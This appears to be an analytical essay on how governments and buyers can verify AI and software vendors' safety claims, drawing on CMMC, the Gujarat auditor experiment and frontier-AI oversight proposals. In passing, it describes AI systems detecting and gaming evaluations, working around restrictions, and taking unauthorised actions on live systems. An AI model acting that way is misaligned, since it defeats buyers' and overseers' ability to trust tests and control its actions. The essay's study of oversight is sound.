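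But on these figures a firm would still pay about two thirds of the cost with no outside assessor. The Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits the assessment firms, had to meet the same 110 requirements itself, and it lists its five greatest burdens as a managed security provider, software licences, documentation, a practice assessment and upkeep (The Cyber AB, 2026). Only the practice assessment came entirely from the prospect of an outside check. Much of the complaint about certification is about the underlying requirements, which contractors had been promising to meet since 2016. A firm that saves most of the $593,800 from the suspension probably wasn't meeting them.

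Some of the requirements may be worth cutting. The Cyber AB says that multifactor authentication, limits on access, activity logs and prompt software updates did most to reduce its risk. It found the paperwork out of proportion to its value. Although it was doing real security work, it also complied superficially, producing some documents mainly to match the wording that assessors looked for.

### Too few assessors

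Davies also said that there were not enough assessors to meet the November deadline (Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026)). She was right about the numbers. The Pentagon's 2024 rule estimated that about 76,000 companies would need an outside assessment. With 110 assessment firms and a three-year cycle, each firm would have to complete

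76,000 / (110 × 3) ≈ 230

assessments a year, or nearly one every working day. Between early 2025 and August 2026, all the firms together issued about 2,000 certificates, or 18 each. Experts who spoke to Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

The shortage was no surprise, since the GAO had criticised the Pentagon in March for having no plan to deal with one. Officials replied that they could not control the private sector's capacity and could waive the requirement if necessary. The GAO objected that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme.

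However, the number of certified individual assessors was growing quickly, from 633 in December 2025 to over 1,100 the following August. The Cyber AB expected sufficient capacity by the end of 2028, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the Pentagon could have kept the outside assessments for its most sensitive contracts and delayed the rest. By suspending them all, it may have made the shortage worse, because Rockwell and others had invested heavily in assessment firms and will be warier of doing so again.

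Davies also objected that an assessment shows a company's security on only one day. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, and she wants continuous checks instead. But she kept self-assessments, which also describe a single point in time.

### Did outside assessment make anyone safer?

Outside assessment made the scores more accurate, at least in the cases where anyone has compared them. A consultant lowered MORSECORP's score by 246 points. The Cyber AB, which is in charge of accrediting assessors, admits that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" that outsiders later supplied. It explains that IT staff who report a gap to their bosses may be reporting their own failure. A machine shop with a part-time IT manager is unlikely to assess itself any better than the Cyber AB did.

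Contractors seem to share these doubts. Their self-assessment scores reached a record high in 2026, but they questioned whether the scores were accurate (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys with similar findings. The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell security products and services to contractors, so they benefit from these doubts.

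There is little evidence either way on whether certified contractors lose less data. Counting reported incidents would not settle the question, because contractors report their own breaches and a company that has just installed better monitoring will discover more of them. The programme had also certified only a small share of contractors when the Pentagon suspended it, and companies that certify early were probably already careful.

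### The secure-software form

The Pentagon's rules concern a contractor's own network. A second federal requirement was more relevant to AI because it concerned how companies build the software they sell. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose network software many federal agencies used. President Joe Biden responded in 2021 with an executive order on cybersecurity, and in 2022 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to use only software whose producer attested to following secure development practices.

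The standard form appeared in March 2024. A chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to attest that the company built software in protected environments, tracked where the components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities, among other things. A company could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside body. A company that could not attest to every practice had to explain which were missing and how it would reduce the risk.

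Agencies collected the forms but did not routinely check them. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered changes that would have required vendors to supply supporting evidence and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to verify attestations. President Trump removed those provisions in June, before they took effect. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the whole mandate, calling the process unproven and burdensome. OMB argued that the mandate had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs. Agencies may still ask for the form.

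OMB's objection was reasonable, because a signature that nobody checks still requires legal review at an honest company and gives the buyer very little information. But the form was unproven partly because the government had cancelled the checks that might have shown whether it worked. OMB's decision also lets each agency decide what to ask for, so a vendor may now face several different forms instead of one.

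### When the outside assessor is in doubt

Outside reports, including the SOC 2 reports on data security that private buyers often request, are only as reliable as the work behind them. In March 2026 TechCrunch reported on an anonymous post that accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of misleading hundreds of customers into thinking they were compliant. The post alleged that many Delve customers had nearly identical reports and that the auditors' conclusions had been written before any auditor reviewed the evidence. Delve denied the accusations, saying that independent auditors issued the reports and that it gave customers templates to help them document their procedures.

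These were allegations by an unnamed author, not findings by a court or regulator. Similar wording alone would not prove them, since small companies that run on the same cloud service often have the same controls and describe them in the same standard phrases. Identical test results, or a conclusion dated before the evidence, would be much harder to explain innocently, but a buyer who receives only the finished report usually can't detect either one.

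### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NIST could write down 110 requirements because defenders had learned from decades of attacks what goes wrong. An assessor can see whether a company has switched on multifactor authentication, and two assessors should reach the same answer. Some AI safety measures can be checked in the same way. An assessor can see whether a developer logs what its agents do and can inspect how it protects model weights from theft. A buyer could list such measures, score them and punish false scores, much as the Pentagon does.

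Nobody can specify a comparable list of steps that would keep a model within its instructions. Developers have training methods that help, but a method that worked on one model may not work on the next. A developer could honestly attest to every item on a checklist and still sell a model that works around its restrictions. Security checklists also leave gaps, as Davies says, but a company that follows one has at least closed the routes that most attackers use.

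Lists also go out of date. NIST revised its standard in May 2024, but the Pentagon still used the previous version in March 2026. The bodies that train assessors told the GAO they could need up to a year to update their materials. A contractor's network changes slowly enough for an old list to remain useful, but an AI product may change several times in that period. Under the Pentagon's approach, a significant change already calls for a new assessment.

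The shortage of assessors should be less severe for frontier models, because only a few companies build them. It could return for the thousands of vendors that build products on those models.

The False Claims Act would also be less useful for AI safety, because prosecutors have no agreed way to show that a vendor's claim of safety was false. The same problem applies to claims of political neutrality. Prosecutors could still pursue vendors that lied about specific tests.

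## Who should check vendors' safety claims, and who should pay for it?

Vendors choose and pay the auditors behind their SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the customer. The resulting distortion is usually hard to measure because nobody knows what an honest audit would have found. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

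### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visited each plant three times a year and measured pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke. The rules included strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and the regulator made little use of the reports because it did not believe them.

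*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the usual system. The other 233 had a new one:

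- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

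Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the usual system, without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. A figure in that range attracts little attention and is easy to invent. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

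The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they were paid and supervised independently, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of particulate readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

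Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants in the usual system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports led plants to clean up where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of violations where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

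The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual system account for part of the reduction, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change mattered on its own. The others probably depend on each other. Without random assignment, plants could still look for a lenient auditor even if the fee were flat, and without back-checks, a randomly assigned auditor could keep the fee and skip the measurements. The researchers estimated a cost of about $1,300 per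 plant and a benefit of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) lists random assignment of auditors among the main features of the new rules. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes random assignment only as "possible", and argues that auditors will not be independent without pooled payment, rotation and penalties for misreporting.

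### Which inspectors find more

Companies that buy from factories abroad often hire auditors to check working conditions there. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to a respected labour standard. Within weeks a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some of them trapped because emergency exits were locked, which the standard prohibited.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) recounts this case and analyses nearly 17,000 audits by one of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms. Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also found fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

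Nobody back-checked these audits, so a low count might mean that a factory was well run, and well-run factories may be more willing to pay for an audit. But the result on payment is in the same direction as that of the Gujarat experiment, which did not have this problem.

The result on returning auditors is hard to apply to AI, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need similar time to learn. One compromise would be to keep an evaluator for two or three years but replace some of the team each year.

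Short and Toffel add in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* that outside monitors are more lenient when they can sell the audited company other services. AIUC is in this position because it both tests AI agents and sells insurance.

But an auditor who is independent of the supplier and has no reason to flatter it can still do as little work as possible. In *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) used data from a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors outperformed independent outside ones. The study covers a single brand, but it gives buyers a reason to supervise the auditors they hire.

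### Would the Gujarat system work for AI?

A similar system for AI would collect fees from developers, pay evaluators from a common fund, assign them at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The last part would need adapting because there are so few frontier developers. Auditors in Gujarat filed many readings, so one who invented them regularly was likely to get caught. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten results and each has a 20% chance of a back-check. The chance that all ten escape is

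0.8^10 = 11%

If five developers each have one audit a year, checking one audit in five would leave four developers unchecked every year. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit would be better.

A bigger difficulty is that two honest teams testing an AI model may get different results because one is better at breaking its safeguards, whereas the colleges in Gujarat could measure pollution with the same instruments as the auditors. A second team could still confirm that the first ran the tests it reported, on the right version of the model, and scored the answers correctly. But it could not determine whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because there is no agreed limit on risk.

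Gujarat also had 42 qualified audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Random assignment offers less protection if only three or four organisations can do the work, because a developer will probably be assigned the same evaluator again.

### OpenAI's plan for government testing without a veto

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a federal law that would require each large developer to hire an independent firm every year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework and the law. Illinois will require a similar audit from 2028. Under OpenAI's proposal, assessors certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic technical reviews.

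Once it had enough staff and expertise, CAISI itself would test the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

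OpenAI also wants to restrict what the government buys and uses. Federal agencies would have to keep frontier systems off government devices unless the systems had a recognised safety evaluation. They also could not buy products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for "sensitive government contexts", a phrase the proposal does not define. The evaluations would cover each system as deployed, including its safeguards. That is sensible, because a vendor can make a product safer than its underlying model by adding filters, or more dangerous by giving it access to powerful tools.

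But the ban would exclude only untested models, so an agency could apparently still buy one that CAISI had tested and strongly criticised. To work as a safety requirement, the ban would also need to include a minimum test result, or at least a rule against buying a model whose developer had ignored a serious recommendation.

The purchase ban would partly offset the deadline rule. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release its model to the public but presumably could not sell it for sensitive government work until someone had evaluated it. Developers that wanted those contracts would have a reason to cooperate with CAISI early.

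### The case for government assessors

In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She objects that developers would hire and pay their own auditors, and recommends rotating auditors and having them selected independently. She also notes that the yearly audit would check whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether its public safety report is complete or too heavily redacted.

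Khan's most original argument is that government assessors could examine every frontier developer, since she counts only about five. Governments use private assessors when there are too many companies for officials to examine, as the Pentagon planned to do under its cybersecurity programme. She argues that government assessors would probably also be quicker to set up than a new industry of certified private firms. They would not depend on the developers for their income, and they could work closely with the agencies that hold classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

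Khan also criticises the rule that grants permission automatically if CAISI misses its deadline, because CAISI's tests would then matter least when it was most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. A draft House bill implies a CAISI budget of roughly $100 million a year. Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts who can earn much more in industry. Many of them will have worked for the developers they examine, so she wants conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods.

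She considers the purchase ban one of the more enforceable parts of the plan, because the government needs no new authority to decide what it buys. But agencies would first need a recognised evaluation, and a rushed ban could limit them to a few established companies.

OpenAI anticipated some of these points in its proposal. It asks the government to build up CAISI before giving it new duties, and argues that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". That is a good argument for a second evaluator, since any one team will miss things, but it doesn't explain why the developer should choose that evaluator. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to keep one government office from controlling every release, and that a mix of public and private assessors may make sense as the number of models grows.

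Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that wants to deny contracts to developers that fail a security review, proposed a mix of government and private examiners in August 2026. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, government examiners would work alone at first. Private firms would join only after an official certified that enough of them were qualified. In the final phase, two accredited firms would examine each developer for each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Developers would pay for the examinations through a fund that the regulator runs, and no examining firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

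A marked difference between the two firms' findings would trigger a review. Of the American proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, because it would reveal whether the firms developers choose are more lenient than the ones the government assigns. Under ARI's proposal, private firms could also check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but the decision about whether the framework is good enough would permanently remain with government officials.

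### Anthropic's plan for a power to block

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would require large developers to engage at least one independent evaluator, which would see the complete risk report and the most capable models. In a published review, the evaluator would say whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions and whether the redactions in the report's public version were justified. This would fill one of the gaps that Khan found in OpenAI's plan.

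Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. Possible remedies in its framework include pooled funding, government ratings of evaluators, and random assignment of the best-rated ones in high-stakes cases. But these are suggestions, and the basic duty would still let a developer choose its own evaluator.

Anthropic's framework differs most from OpenAI's plan in that the government could stop a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same day, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails its safety tests. The framework is more cautious. It lists ways to "block or deter" dangerous releases and says that policymakers could begin with a lighter version.

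Under the version Anthropic describes in most detail, an agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse, such as requiring the agency to go to court and forbidding it to rely on its own assessment of the risk.

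That last safeguard would limit political favouritism, but it would put great pressure on the evaluator, because a developer has much more to gain from a lenient evaluator if a single finding can stop a major release. Pooled payment and random assignment therefore matter more under Anthropic's plan than under OpenAI's, where a bad result would mainly damage the developer's reputation.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its lead. The proposed duties would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Small competitors would be exempt, but one that grew past the threshold would face costs that Anthropic can easily afford. OpenAI's plan also suits OpenAI, since it would replace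 state laws on frontier safety while leaving release decisions to developers.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models came two days after Amodei's essay appeared. A law like the one Anthropic proposes would give officials a more formal power to block models, but also make them explain and defend its use.

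### Four ways to organise the checking

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Skill | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor chosen and paid by the vendor | Weak, because the auditor can lose the customer | Can be deep, but the vendor sets the terms | Varies, and the vendor may prefer a less demanding auditor | The vendor |
| Evaluator assigned at random and paid from a common fund | Strong if the fee covers the work and someone repeats some of the tests | Deep only if a law or contract requires it | Limited by the small number of qualified evaluators | All developers, through a levy |
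| Government tester | Independent of the vendor, but not of political pressure | Can include classified information, though US developers still give access voluntarily | High at the best institutes, if they can keep their staff | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |
| Buyer's own tests | Strong, unless the buyer already depends on the vendor | Usually limited to the product on sale | Good for the buyer's own cases, poor for rare dangers | Each buyer separately |

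A government tester is probably the best choice for checking safety claims about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control while there are so few frontier developers. Anthropic already voluntarily submits its models to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute before release. But a developer that can withdraw its cooperation has some influence over the tester, so giving the tester a legal right of access would be a clear improvement.

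The government also has its own interests, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. CAISI belongs to the same Commerce Department that imposed the export controls. An independent evaluator, paid from a common fund, could examine the same models as CAISI and publish any disagreement with its findings. That would make it harder for officials to fail a company they disliked or pass one they favoured.

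Money should not be a serious obstacle. If five developers shared a cost of $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 4% for one that earns $500 million, so a levy in proportion to revenue would be fairer. If 2,000 buyers instead spent $50,000 each on separate tests, the total would also be $100 million, and none of them would have had access to a developer's internal workings.

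Vendor-paid audits are good enough for routine controls, such as limits on access to customer data, provided the buyer occasionally checks a sample of the evidence. Buyers should still test reliability and bias themselves.

No American law yet provides for pooled payment, but buyers could arrange it without one. If 600 members of the GovAI Coalition each contributed $2,000 a year, they would have $1.2 million a year to pay evaluators. The coalition could assign these evaluators at random to products that many members want to buy, and members could refuse to consider any vendor that denied the evaluator access. A large developer might turn down such a request from one city, but it would have more to lose by turning down hundreds.

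## What should a contract ask for?

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can check only what the contract requires, and most AI contracts require very little about safety. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 state contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They classified 77% as boilerplate. Only 2.4%, about 90 provisions, concerned fairness or accountability, so more than half of the contracts must have had no such provisions.

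Several organisations now offer buyers a better starting point. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a voluntary schedule that a public body can attach to a contract. In May 2025, IEEE, an engineering association, published IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for buying AI. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, has a guide for officials. Kim and Kesari's proposals for American states come from the Federation of American Scientists.

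| Text | What it specifies | What the buyer still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Duties on testing, documents, logs, human control, corrections and audits | The required accuracy and most of the technical measures |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Six processes: defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, negotiating and monitoring | Requirements for the particular product |
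| Open Contracting Partnership's guide | Advice on pilots, payment, penalties and exit | The clauses, though it lists models to adapt |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposals | Standard clauses, review by level of risk, and fact sheets as a condition of award and renewal | The clauses, until a group of states drafts them |

### Rewriting a weak request

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about housing, and its draft tender asks bidders to "describe your approach to safety testing". A vendor could reply:

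> Safety is central to our work. Internal and external experts test our models rigorously, in line with leading international frameworks, and we monitor performance continuously.

An official would have no grounds to reject this answer, because it describes an approach, even though the vendor could have written it without testing the chatbot.

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest a way to sharpen such language. The buyer turns a principle into something the system must do, then writes that as a mandatory requirement, a scoring criterion or an acceptance test. In their example, staff must be able to override every AI recommendation, and the system must log both the recommendation and the final decision. They have not tried the method on a real tender, but it is easy to apply here. The city could write:

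> Submit a report of tests on the chatbot you are offering, completed in the 90 days before the bid deadline. The report must:
>
> 1. identify the version tested, including the underlying model, its standing instructions, its filters, and the tools and data it can access
> 2. give the number of test conversations and the number of failures for each of three faults: wrong advice that could cause a tenant to lose money, a home or a legal right; disclosure of another tenant's data; and help with forging a tenancy document
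> 3. include the questions, the answers and the marking rules
> 4. list every other test for these faults on the same version, with its result
> 5. name whoever ran the tests and whoever paid for them, with a contact for each
>
> The city will reject any bid that leaves out an item. Before awarding the contract, it will ask the same version 1,000 questions of its own and reject any product that gives more than three seriously wrong answers.

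The vendor's reply now fails on every item. The city could also reject a vendor that wrote "our underlying model scored 98% on a leading safety benchmark", because that score is for another company's model without the chatbot's own instructions, filters and data.

The EU clauses contain part of this. The supplier must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance and provide signed, dated test reports. But the annex for specifying the required accuracy is blank, which is why the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the article on accuracy and security an "empty shell" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*.

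Filling in the blank takes some arithmetic. Suppose a good chatbot gives seriously wrong advice once in 1,000 answers and a bad one once in 100.

| The city's test | Chance that the good chatbot passes | Chance that the bad chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, no serious errors allowed | 74% | 5% |
| 300 questions, one allowed | 96% | 20% |
| 1,000 questions, three allowed | 98% | 1% |

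With 300 questions, a pass mark of zero errors would wrongly reject the good chatbot about a quarter of the time. The longer test separates the two chatbots much better but costs more. If a housing officer needs three minutes to mark each answer, 1,000 answers take 50 hours, so the city would probably test only the top one or two bidders.

### How a vendor could still game it

The vendor could fill its own test with easy questions and report no failures. The city would receive the questions, but only someone who knows housing law would notice that they were easy. The vendor could also leave out a test that went badly, and the city might never learn of it. Unlike a claim that testing was "rigorous", which nobody could disprove, that omission would be a specific lie, and in a federal contract it could bring False Claims Act penalties.

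The city's own questions are harder to game, but a chatbot that told every tenant to phone the housing office would never give wrong advice, so the city has to limit useless answers too. A vendor might also recognise the city's test account and route its questions to a stronger and more expensive model, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Testing through ordinary residents' accounts would make this harder.

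The simplest trick for a vendor is to pass the test honestly and switch to a cheaper model after signing. The rewritten requirement doesn't prevent this, so the contract needs further terms.

### Access for the buyer

The EU clauses let the buyer demand a test in the buyer's environment, but the supplier runs it. The buyer can also audit the supplier once a calendar year, or when the system changes substantially, and publish the conclusions. The supplier must open its premises and make staff available for interviews. The buyer pays the auditor and compensates the supplier for reasonable costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier has broken its obligations. This keeps the auditor independent of the supplier, but a small buyer may be unable to afford an audit.

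Testing in the buyer's own offices guards against products that work only in a demonstration. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) recommends a paid pilot before full deployment and data from real use rather than benchmarks from controlled settings. Vendors sometimes offer the pilot free. Gisele Waters, who chaired the group behind IEEE 3119, told NASPO (2025), the association of American state procurement officials, that free pilots can be dangerous. The product becomes embedded in the organisation, often without public debate, and is then hard to remove.

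Access is harder to secure when the vendor built its product on another company's model, because a reseller can't open the developer's offices to an auditor. An article in the National Law Review recommends flow-down terms and says the vendor should answer for its subcontractors, but warns that a model developer's own terms may conflict with the customer's. If the vendor is responsible for its subcontractors, the customer has someone to hold liable even if it still can't inspect the developer.

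### Notice and retesting when the model changes

Under the EU clauses, the supplier must reassess the system after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's intended purpose. The supplier will usually decide whether a change qualifies, but often nobody can know whether an update affects safety until someone tests it.

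A buyer would do better to choose a trigger that requires no judgement, such as any change to the model, instructions, filters or tools listed in the bid. The vendor would give 30 days' notice, keep the old version running in the meantime, and let the city repeat its test. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* adds that contracts should include a procedure for returning to an earlier version. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes turning residents' complaints into tests that a city can rerun on each release, to keep updates from bringing back old faults.

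These terms can cause problems. If the vendor updates the chatbot every month and the city repeats the full test each time, marking takes 600 hours a year. The city could use the full test for a new model and a 300-question version, which takes 15 hours to mark, for smaller changes. Waiting 30 days would leave a known security flaw open, so the contract needs an exception for urgent fixes, with same-day notice and testing afterwards. Some small vendors could not promise to keep an old version, because the underlying model's developer decides when to retire it.

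### Incident reports with a defined trigger

The EU clauses mention incident reporting only as a procedure that the supplier's quality system must include. The supplier must tell the buyer when it corrects a breach of the clauses, but the clauses set no deadline for reporting an incident and do not define a serious one. A supplier could decide that an embarrassing incident was not serious, and the city might first learn of it from the news.

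The city can avoid this by listing events instead of degrees of harm. The vendor would have to report within 72 hours of learning that the model, whoever was using it, had:

- gained access to a real system or to real data without permission
- taken an action on a live system that its instructions prohibited
- given a real user advice with one of the faults named in the tender

The list would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt. But it could produce too many reports, because a busy chatbot with a low error rate may still give bad advice every day. A monthly count would be enough for bad advice.

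A vendor that keeps no records will report few incidents, even if many occur. The EU clauses partly address this by requiring the system to keep logs automatically and the supplier to store them for the length of the contract. Real-time access for the buyer is optional. The logs will often contain residents' private conversations, so the city also has to limit who can read them.

### Remedies the buyer can use

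Under the EU clauses, a supplier is in default if it misses the buyer's deadline for repairing defects found in an audit. But the clauses contain no terms on payment or liability, so the consequences of default depend on the rest of the contract. A city gains fairly little by attaching the clauses to a contract with no penalties.

The Open Contracting Partnership suggests paying for tested results, setting penalties for missed targets, and including a right to terminate with 60 to 90 days' notice. Holding back part of the price is probably the easiest remedy to enforce. If the city keeps $100,000 of a $1 million price until the chatbot has worked properly for six months, it doesn't have to sue to recover that money. But a small vendor may struggle to wait for the money and may raise its price.

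A right to terminate is little use to a city that can't manage without the product. The state contracts that Kim and Kesari describe lasted seven years on average. Their rule of "no test, no renewal" would apply to such contracts about once every seven years, and to one-year contracts every year. But shorter contracts mean more tendering and give vendors less reason to adapt their products to one customer.

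Michigan's experience suggests that buyers do not always require testing and audits, even after a system fails. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's automated system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud. The state later replaced it under a ten-year contract worth about $78 million. According to Kim and Kesari, neither the original contract nor the new one had meaningful terms on bias testing or independent performance audits.

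### Stricter terms for riskier uses

Few buyers could justify all these terms for a tool that suggests headlines. San José's Digital Privacy Office assesses the risk of each AI purchase a city department requests and approves low-risk systems quickly. For high-risk systems, it carries out an impact assessment and requires the vendor to fill in an AI FactSheet, which many vendors have answered poorly. Security and privacy staff then review the product, and the city tests it. AGS's *Legal update no. 327*, from the Australian government's legal service, likewise advises buyers to choose clauses based on how they will use the AI and the risks of that use.

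The EU offers a light version of its clauses for systems that are not high-risk under the AI Act. An article-by-article comparison from the Oregon State Bar shows that the light version keeps nearly the same duties on testing and risk management but has no section on audits. Oddly, it requires the supplier to help with a fundamental rights assessment, while the high-risk version makes that help optional.

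Sanchez-Graells warns that public buyers may choose the light version to avoid work. San José reduces this danger by having an office outside the purchasing department set the risk level. The level should also depend on what the system can do. A chatbot that only answers questions needs fewer safeguards than one that can cancel a tenancy, and the city should reassess the simpler chatbot before giving it that power.

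### Small vendors, inexperienced buyers and misleading metrics

Test reports, like cybersecurity assessments, burden small vendors most. If the city's report cost a hypothetical $30,000 to produce, that would be 3% of a $1 million contract, roughly the median for state AI contracts, but 30% of a $100,000 one. Kim and Kesari argue that standard clauses help small companies, which often have no staff to work out what each agency wants. That is plausible if many buyers accept the same report, but if every city writes its own version, the costs will mostly favour large vendors.

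Inexperienced buyers are a more serious problem. Sanchez-Graells argues that only a few skilled public bodies could complete the blank annexes to the EU model clauses, and that those bodies hardly need the clauses. The others will copy an industry standard or accept whatever figures the vendor proposes. He wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. His criticism applies more to security or loss of control than to ordinary reliability, since a housing officer can recognise bad housing advice.

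IEEE 3119 includes more than 26 tools to help buyers. Cari Miller, who worked on the standard with Waters, told NASPO that the buying team should also include the manager who will use the system, IT staff and a lawyer. A large city can assemble such a team, but a small town may have one person who buys everything. That person would still lack the rest of the team's expertise even with the 177-page standard, which one online standards shop lists at about €167.

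Even a skilled buyer can choose a bad metric. The Open Contracting Partnership warns officials against relying on "accuracy" alone. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system accuses 10,000 people, including 700 of the fraudsters. It wrongly accuses 9,300 people and misses 300 fraudsters, so it is right about 90.4% of claims even though 93% of its accusations are false. A vendor could meet a 90% accuracy target with results like these. Kim and Kesari report a 93% false-positive rate for Michigan's system, which probably means that 93% of its accusations were wrong.

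Vendors will also work towards whatever the contract measures. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends buying outcomes, such as "Reduce documentation time by 40%", but a vendor could meet that target by producing shorter and worse notes. The buyer should pair the target with a limit on errors and change the test questions regularly. Changing the questions makes results harder to compare from year to year, so the buyer could keep a fixed set for comparison and use a fresh set to decide whether the vendor passes.

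### Vendors strong enough to refuse

A large developer may decline a city's terms. Even the federal GSA, which has far more bargaining power than a city, has made concessions. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that after strong objections from industry, the GSA's June draft protected vendors' trade secrets and gave them a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. Some of those changes may have been improvements.

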